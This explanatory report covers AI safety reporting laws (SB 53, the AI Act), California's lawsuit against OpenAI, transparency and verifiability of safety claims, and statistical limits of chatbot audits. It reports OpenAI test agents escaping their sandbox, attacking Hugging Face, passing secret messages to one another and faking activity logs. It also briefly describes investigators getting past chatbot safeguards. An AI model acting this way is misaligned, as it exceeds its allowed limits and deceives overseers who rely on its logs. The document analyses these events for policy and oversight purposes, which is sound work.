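| Safety plans | SB 53: in force | Public | Large developers, 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None required |
| Safety plans | SB 315: from 2028 | Public | Large developers | Annual independent audit |
| Incidents | AI Act, Article 55: in force | AI Office and national authorities | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Commission may investigate |
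| Incidents | SB 53: in force | State emergency office | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | State reviews the report |
| Incidents | RAISE and SB 315: from 2027 | State authorities | Frontier developers | No routine outside investigation |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Goyal, Cen and Ho write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, likewise told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

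SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

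The breach caused no known physical injury, so the provisions on weights and loss of control do not apply. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and nobody has suggested that the breach did harm on that scale.

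The remaining provision, on deception, has several conditions. When Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available method to complete their task. Evidence of concealment emerged in late August, after Snow had spoken. According to Mission Local, METR's report found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its monitoring.

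Some accounts treat the breach as excluded from the law because it began during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Goyal and colleagues likewise summarize the definition as covering behaviour outside an evaluation. The statutory exception is narrower. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deception to defeat the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It did not plan for the agents to leave the sandbox and attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply.

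The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does. The financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the risk of a future disaster. But hundreds of agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered, which is the kind of conduct the law's definition of catastrophic risk describes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls. The statute does not define "materially increased", so a court would have to decide how much weight to give this evidence.

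Goyal and colleagues are therefore right about the position the state took, but the law is less clear than they suggest. In July OpenAI had a good argument that it did not need to report. That argument weakened when evidence of faked logs emerged, and it now depends mostly on two undefined words. The 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so the later evidence could in principle have created a duty that was not apparent at first.

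The definition is also circular in practice. A developer has to report only if a model deceived it or revealed a greater danger, but an authority may need the report to find out whether that happened. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or expose a security failure. They would also give agencies power to investigate. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines will produce faster reports of the same narrow set of incidents.

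California might have learned little even from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the developer to disclose how secure the sandbox was, how it discovered the problem, or whether there had been earlier warnings. The office would also have kept the report confidential.

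Large developers submit summaries of internal risk every three months, which could give the state some information, but only if the developer has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company may do fewer or less rigorous assessments if each one creates a duty to report and the law sets no minimum. Victims of an attack may have separate reporting duties. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and European rules on notifying breaches of personal data still apply when the attacker is an AI agent. Under those rules, the organization whose data were exposed must give notice, and the rules cover the data, not the safety of the model.

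A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI has nevertheless asked California to strengthen the law, about a month after learning of the breach, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The public learned of these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them or a victim noticed first.

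### Penalties under SB 53 and the other state laws

Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for making false statements, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law also bans smaller frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

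An early dispute showed that judging compliance can depend on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A developer that writes its own framework and also interprets it has an advantage over an outsider trying to prove a breach.

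Employees may know things that a published document leaves out. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

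### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

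A company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. That gives a developer a much stronger financial reason to answer accurately than SB 53 does. But these powers help only if the Commission notices that an answer may be wrong or chooses to test the model.

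### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof that the company intended to deceive. California can therefore challenge OpenAI's safety assurances without first proving that the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident.

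The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. According to the complaint, the company assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta also claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on internet-connected computers.

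The complaint also alleges that after the breach, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of the incidents. Not all of them were successful attacks, and the number does not show how serious they were.

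Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

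OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour since the breach, citing stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, which conflicts with the state's account of the investigation.

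Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). That amount is far below SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but the total would depend on how many violations the court counted. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

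Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law because they cannot sue under SB 53's penalty clause. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organizations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The plaintiffs allege that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

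## How transparency, verifiability and safety claims differ

California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on the company's assurance that it tested experimental models under strict control. Customers could read the assurance but could not check it. Even if it was true, it was little evidence of whether the released models were safe to use. What a developer discloses, whether others can verify it and whether the model is safe are separate questions.

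### Three definitions

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines transparency as making information about a developer's operations or its AI systems available to people inside and outside the organization. A developer can be transparent to one audience and not to another. For example, SB 53 requires developers to give the state confidential risk summaries that the public does not see. The definition does not require the information to be true.

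A statement is verifiable for someone who could find out, with the access they have and as surely as they need to, whether it is true. For example, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attacks on a simulated network. Another evaluator with the same snapshot of the model and the same simulated network could repeat the test. Seven or nine successes would support the finding, since the model doesn't act identically each time, but one success would cast doubt on it. A customer has neither the snapshot nor the network and has to rely on the institute's report, so it makes little sense to call the finding verifiable without saying for whom. A verifiable statement may also be false, or nobody may have checked it.

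A safety claim is a statement that a system, in a given use, keeps a given harm below a tolerated level. "Our chatbot is safe" is incomplete because it names only the system. A complete claim might be that when adults use the chatbot on the company's website, it helps with fewer than one in 1,000 requests to write a fraudulent email. Changing the system, use, harm or tolerated level produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence. A business that connects to the same model without the website's system prompt may see a higher rate, and a bank whose customers receive the emails may want a much lower limit.

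### Where the idea of verifiable claims comes from

Brundage and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google and many universities and research groups, began their work with a workshop on trust in AI in San Francisco in April 2019. While writing, they narrowed their subject from trust in general to claims that evidence could support or undermine. Many companies had adopted ethical principles by then, but outsiders often could not tell whether the companies followed them. They compare AI developers with aircraft manufacturers, which passengers trust because of the technology, laws and institutions behind them rather than their publicity about safety.

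*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can affect how likely we think they are to be true. A statement is falsifiable if some possible finding would show it to be wrong. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof.

Even the looser standard is hard to meet. Of the six sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list, five are promises about what a developer will do. One is to work with qualified third parties to evaluate the risks of publishing a system, and an outsider could later ask those parties whether this happened. Another is to act in a way that "aligns with society's interests", and it is hard to imagine a finding that would convince everyone that a developer had broken that promise.

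Parties also differ in what they want to verify and whether they have the means to do it. A regulator may want to trace the cause of an accident, while a competitor may want to know whether a rival is cutting corners. An academic may know how to repeat a large experiment but lack the computing power. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers reasons to behave well.

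### Five cases

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's safety practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Suppose such a plan commits staff to stop a release if a test result crosses a certain threshold. The developer is transparent about the commitment because anyone can read it, but customers can't verify whether staff kept to it. Only someone with outside-the-box access, such as an investigator who has the company's messages and test logs, could do that.

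With open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, outsiders can check claims about behavior much more easily than claims about training data, which the developers have largely not disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked for five kinds of information about the properties of each model's training data, including its size, mix of languages and subject matter. DeepSeek and Alibaba each disclosed only the size.

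A developer might also keep a model secret and use cryptography to prove that the model scored 90% on a published test. Anyone who could check the proof could verify the score, but the public would learn nothing else about the model. Whether the score was relevant to safety would depend on the test.

A model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous if its developer publishes every relevant fact and outsiders confirm them all. Anthropic disclosed something similar in June 2026, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make them considerably more able to do harm. Independent confirmation would make the public better informed, but it would reduce the danger only if someone acted on it.

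Finally, a company may use a small model to sort its own invoices and publish nothing about it. The model may be perfectly safe, and the lack of published information is not evidence of danger. But outsiders have no grounds for confidence in the model and no safety claim to verify.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Transparency is easier to measure than safety, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured it since 2023. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

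Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to give a first response. The average score rose by almost 10 points during this stage, mostly because companies corrected or added information.

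Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average transparency score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Although DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, they also scored in the middle, with 32 and 26.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall probably overstates how much less companies now disclose, because the indicators changed. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

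Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly points out that a company's transparency score reflects what it discloses, not how good its model is. The score also doesn't show that the disclosures are true. IBM earned a point for stating that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly estimate such costs, so few readers could tell if the true figure were $15 million. The cost also has no bearing on whether Granite is safe. For some indicators, a company can earn the point without supplying the information if it states that it doesn't have it and names the supplier it depends on.

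The index's closest measure of verifiability is whether developers publish the code and prompts others need to repeat their tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of ability, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for others to reproduce them. Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM made its risk tests reproducible. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not reproduce any of it.

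### What would settle a statement

Different kinds of statements need different kinds of evidence. The examples below concern a model used for legal research.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour occurs | The model sometimes invents court cases | One confirmed example |
| A behaviour never occurs | The model never invents court cases | One example refutes it, but no number of tests proves it |
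| How often a behaviour occurs | The model invents a case in fewer than 1% of answers to lawyers | A large enough sample of lawyers' questions, within a margin of error |
| What the developer did | The company tested for invented cases before release | Records, logs and staff |
| What the developer will do | The company will withdraw the model if the rate passes 5% | Nothing yet, only its later conduct |

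One example is enough only if others can confirm that the model produced it, since a screenshot may be fake. A model's output is also partly random, so the same question may get a sound answer next time, and a checker may have to ask it repeatedly.

Nobody can rule out a behaviour by testing every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> different strings of ten words, and real prompts can run to thousands of words. Most of those strings are nonsense, but some nonsense strings can bypass a model's safeguards. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and may miss the one that triggers the behaviour. At best, their tests support an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in conversations like the ones they tried.

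A frequency is meaningful only for a stated set of conversations. For example, Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% for Opus 5's attempts to get around restrictions covered only use inside the company. The rate might be very different in conversations with criminals.

To find out whether a developer ran a certain test in March, an evaluator has to check records and ask people, because talking to the model can't establish it. Records can also be wrong, like the logs that agents faked in the Hugging Face attack.

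An outsider can judge how believable a developer's promise is by asking whether the company has kept similar promises and whether it would face a penalty for breaking this one. But the outsider cannot use the answers to verify in advance that the company will keep its promise.

### Safety cases

To argue that a model is safe, a developer usually has to combine several of these kinds of statement. Other industries do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when development starts and keep it current until they retire the system.

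Brundage and colleagues describe a widely used way to build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, which may depend on smaller claims. Evidence can come from tests, the system's design, how the developer built it or past experience with it. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a bank claims that its chatbot will never reveal one customer's balance to another. As evidence, it offers 5,000 test conversations without a leak, and design documents showing that the chatbot can open only the account of the customer who has logged in. The tests alone cannot show that a leak will never happen. The design supports a better argument, because the chatbot cannot reveal a balance it cannot read. This argument still assumes that the login system works, so a reviewer who doubts the argument knows to examine that system.

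In industries that use safety cases, an independent reviewer, often provided by a regulator, usually challenges the argument. A company that approves its own safety case has no such challenge, however carefully it sets out its reasoning.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to frontier developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This definition is reasonable, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

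### Whether a test measures what it claims to

An argument for safety can also fail because a test does not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines it by systematically reviewing 445 articles about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. If a benchmark for intelligence has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The paper warns that such benchmarks can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policies, and it offers a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

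Most benchmarks are public, so other researchers can rerun them and confirm a score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts this as an advantage, but notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities.

Suppose an outsider confirms that a model answers 95% of the questions in a virology exam correctly. The outsider would still have little idea whether the model was dangerous. The model may have learned virology, or the questions may have been in its training data. Readers usually can't tell which, because none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Answering exam questions is also very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

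### One claim about biological weapons, part by part

An example of a safety claim is "this model gives no meaningful help towards a novel biological weapon". Anthropic reached a similar but narrower conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model that falls short of CB-2 could still help a good deal, for example by saving such an expert months of work. Somebody has to define "meaningful" before anyone can check the statement, and CB-2 is one possible definition.

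Anthropic ran automated tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 and had experts and non-experts try to get useful help from it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion about risk depends on these human exercises. In them, the model fell short on strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

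The public can read the published results but cannot confirm them. An evaluator with the transcripts and the experts' notes could confirm them, and could also have other experts grade the same transcripts to see whether they agree. Ordinary customers can't repeat the exercises, because Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and the safeguards on the public version would interfere.

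Someone must also confirm that Anthropic tested the version it released. The company can check this in its own records, but an outsider would need those records or some way to compare the tested and released versions. For other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a checkpoint similar to the final version. Testing that checkpoint may be enough, but someone has to show that the later changes could not have affected the ability being tested.

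A model may also fail a test that it could have passed with more time, better instructions or better tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The reviewers suspect that elicitation was poor in one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend up to two or three hours on the test, while the model had a GPU (a processor suited to AI), one million tokens and up to two hours of tool use.

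The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times more resources than the model. They price the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour. The estimate is rough, since at those prices the humans' time was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens, before counting the GPU. Their concern applies whatever the exact ratio, because the test understated the model's ability if its score was still rising when its tokens ran out. Anthropic could address this by publishing scores for several budgets.

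An outside evaluator could look for hidden ability with a larger budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues add that the model's written reasoning can help an evaluator tell a refusal or poor performance from a real limit. Better testing can make evaluators more confident that they have found the limit, but not certain, because "the model cannot do this" is a claim that something never happens.

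For the public version, the statement also depends on whether the safeguards hold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because people who want to do harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. Outsiders can verify that such filters sometimes fail by finding one trick that gets past them, but unsuccessful attempts show only that those particular tricks did not work. With Mythos 5.1, protection depends partly on whom Anthropic accepts as a user, and checking that would require the company's records. Neither the filters nor the vetting would help if someone stole the weights.

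Suppose outsiders could confirm everything so far, and everyone agreed that releasing the model would raise the chance of a biological attack in the next year from 100 in a million to 101 in a million. One person might accept this risk because the model would speed up vaccine research. Another might refuse because an attack could kill people who never used the model and had no say in its release. They agree on the risk but disagree about how to weigh the benefits against the possible deaths, and about who has the right to decide. These are judgements that no evaluator can verify by measurement. In practice, nobody can estimate the chance of an attack so precisely, which leaves even more to judgement.

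An outsider can verify some facts about the decision, such as who made it, what limit they used and whether they set the limit before they saw the results. If a legislature set a limit by law, whether a model stayed below it would be a question of fact, though a very hard one to answer. The limit itself would still reflect the legislators' judgement.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. Because they worked from the evidence Anthropic had published, they could judge whether the conclusion followed from the reported results, but not whether the report was accurate or complete. They found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, they want an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, question the company and publish a conclusion.

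### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Anthropic presents its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold as a judgement rather than a measurement, writing "we judge" and adding that it holds this view "with some uncertainty". In June it had also judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Readers can't tell from these phrases whether the company had become more confident by September or had only changed its wording.

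In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic instead described the help the model could give to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons as "limited", again with uncertainty. "Limited" doesn't specify an amount, so readers may understand it very differently, and it is hard to think of a test result that would prove it wrong.

In July, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". This describes a decision about precautions, which a company can make without having proved that the model is dangerous. An outsider with enough access could check whether the company applied those precautions. None of these cards contains a claim as strong as "no meaningful help", so a legislator or journalist who summarized them that way would overstate Anthropic's claims.

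## What testing by queries can show about a model's behaviour

Journalists, government offices and university researchers need only an account to test a public chatbot. They send it questions, read the answers and count the failures. This black-box testing can show that a failure happens, estimate how often it happens on a given set of questions, and compare how the model treats different groups or how successive versions behave.

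### Showing that a failure exists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in November 2026 on a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a homemade bomb scenario and the other two to an electrical grid scenario. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, safeguards activated on all four. The investigators got around them and had usable attack information in less than 12 hours.

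GAO tested each chatbot once. One successful attempt to get past the safeguards refutes a claim that they always hold, but it can't show how often such attempts would work or which chatbot is safest. GAO acknowledged that its sample was not statistically significant. It also said the details in the plans were not new, so the test is weak evidence that the chatbots gave investigators anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

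### How often a failure happens

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no failures. The failure rate may be zero, or it may be too low for a failure to have appeared in 3,000 questions. If the true rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of finding none in n questions is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

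If none of 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses of the chatbot would produce 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the type of failure. A wrong date in one answer out of 1,000 does little harm. But if a trick for getting weapon instructions works once in 1,000 tries, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

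Luck can strongly affect the result of a small test. When Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attacks on UK AISI's simulated network, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 44% to 97%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a larger test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and on average the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. For one chatbot with that score, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the chatbot usually debunks such stories, but not to rank two chatbots that score 70% and 80%.

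### Comparing groups and versions

An employer that screens job applications with a language model may want to know whether the model favours white applicants. Suppose an evaluator sends the model 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and it recommends interviews for about half of them. The 95% margin of error for the gap between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 4.4 percentage points. The evaluator could easily miss a gap of two points, which would mean 2,000 fewer interviews for one group if each group sent 100,000 applications. A margin of one point requires about 19,200 applications per group, because halving the margin takes four times as many applications.

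In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models. They took 6,006 real American job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, and the researchers took these from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names. They asked each model to say yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant.

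GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, accepted applicants with white names at a rate 2.12 percentage points higher than applicants with Black names. In 953 of 24,024 matched pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. It treated both applicants alike in the rest, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024. Matching also made the result more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, whereas two separate samples of the same size could have had a margin of up to 0.9 points.

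None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. An earlier OpenAI model had favoured white names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. An employer relying on an audit from 2023 could therefore be wrong even about which group the current model favours. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but their test can't confirm this.

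A model can also pass a bias test for one characteristic and fail it for another. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap but favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest gap in the audit.

A finding of no bias is harder to interpret than a finding of bias, because the test may have been too weak to detect any. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) checked for this by planting artificial gaps in their data. They sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 36 comparisons with a 5% chance of a false alarm each would produce about two false alarms on average.

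When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 places in the rankings of emergency patients, their method measured it as 0.48. It could not reliably distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 places from zero. These tests show roughly how large a gap the audit would have caught. In the rankings for job applications, they could rule out a penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not do so in the rankings for loans or emergency care.

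They also found that the first person on a list gained 0.11 places, about as much as the largest difference they measured between groups. An evaluator who always listed the white applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

### Test questions and real use

These calculations apply only to the kind of questions the evaluator asked. Suppose all 3,000 failure-free trials were in English, but a tenth of real uses are in Swahili, and the model fails in 2% of those. Ten million uses would then produce 20,000 failures, twice the calculated maximum, even if the model never failed in English.

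Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, 2026) measured how far an unrepresentative sample can mislead an auditor. They simulated 20 auditors, each with a different collection of online comments, who tested whether a model was more likely to flag comments about one religious group as toxic. Each auditor's estimate of this bias could fall between −1 and 1. The middle 90% of estimates spanned 0.14 when the collections were similar and 1.81 when they were very different. In the second case, many auditors found a bias in the wrong direction, and none could have told from their own data whether the result came from the model or from their sample.

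Realistic test data are hard to get because privacy law protects job applications and medical records. Biswas and colleagues suggest that hospitals, employers and civil society groups each test the model on their own records and share only the totals. But a participant who secretly works for the developer can invent totals. In their simulation, two dishonest participants among 22 were enough to make an unfair model look fair. Their remedy is to run the audit in rounds and give less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones.

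### Repeated questions and grading errors

The 3/n bound also assumes that each trial provides new information. If an evaluator asks 300 questions ten times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, there are only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound is 1% rather than 0.1%. Gao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because each job posting appeared in four pairs. Their main conclusions held when they recalculated the uncertainty using each posting, rather than each pair, as the unit.

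Someone also has to decide which answers are failures. The startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the startup graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

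Suppose such a grader wrongly marks 10% of correct answers as errors and misses 10% of the real errors. A measured rate of 36% would then mean a true rate of about 32.5%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But the same grader would be nearly useless for measuring rare failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 10%, and almost every flagged failure would be a false alarm. A grader that misses failures also makes a model look safer than it is. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 trials without a flagged failure are still consistent with a true rate of 0.2%. Evaluators can estimate these errors by having people check a random sample of the grades, including answers that passed.

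### Changes after the test

A developer can change a model, its system prompt or its filters the day after a test, and customers often can't tell whether the tested model is still the one in use. A chatbot that searches the web may also give a different answer because the web has changed. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the chatbot benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, has a title that describes this problem. An evaluator can repeat the same questions at regular intervals but must also add new ones, because the developer may train the model on questions that have become public.

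### Models that recognise a test

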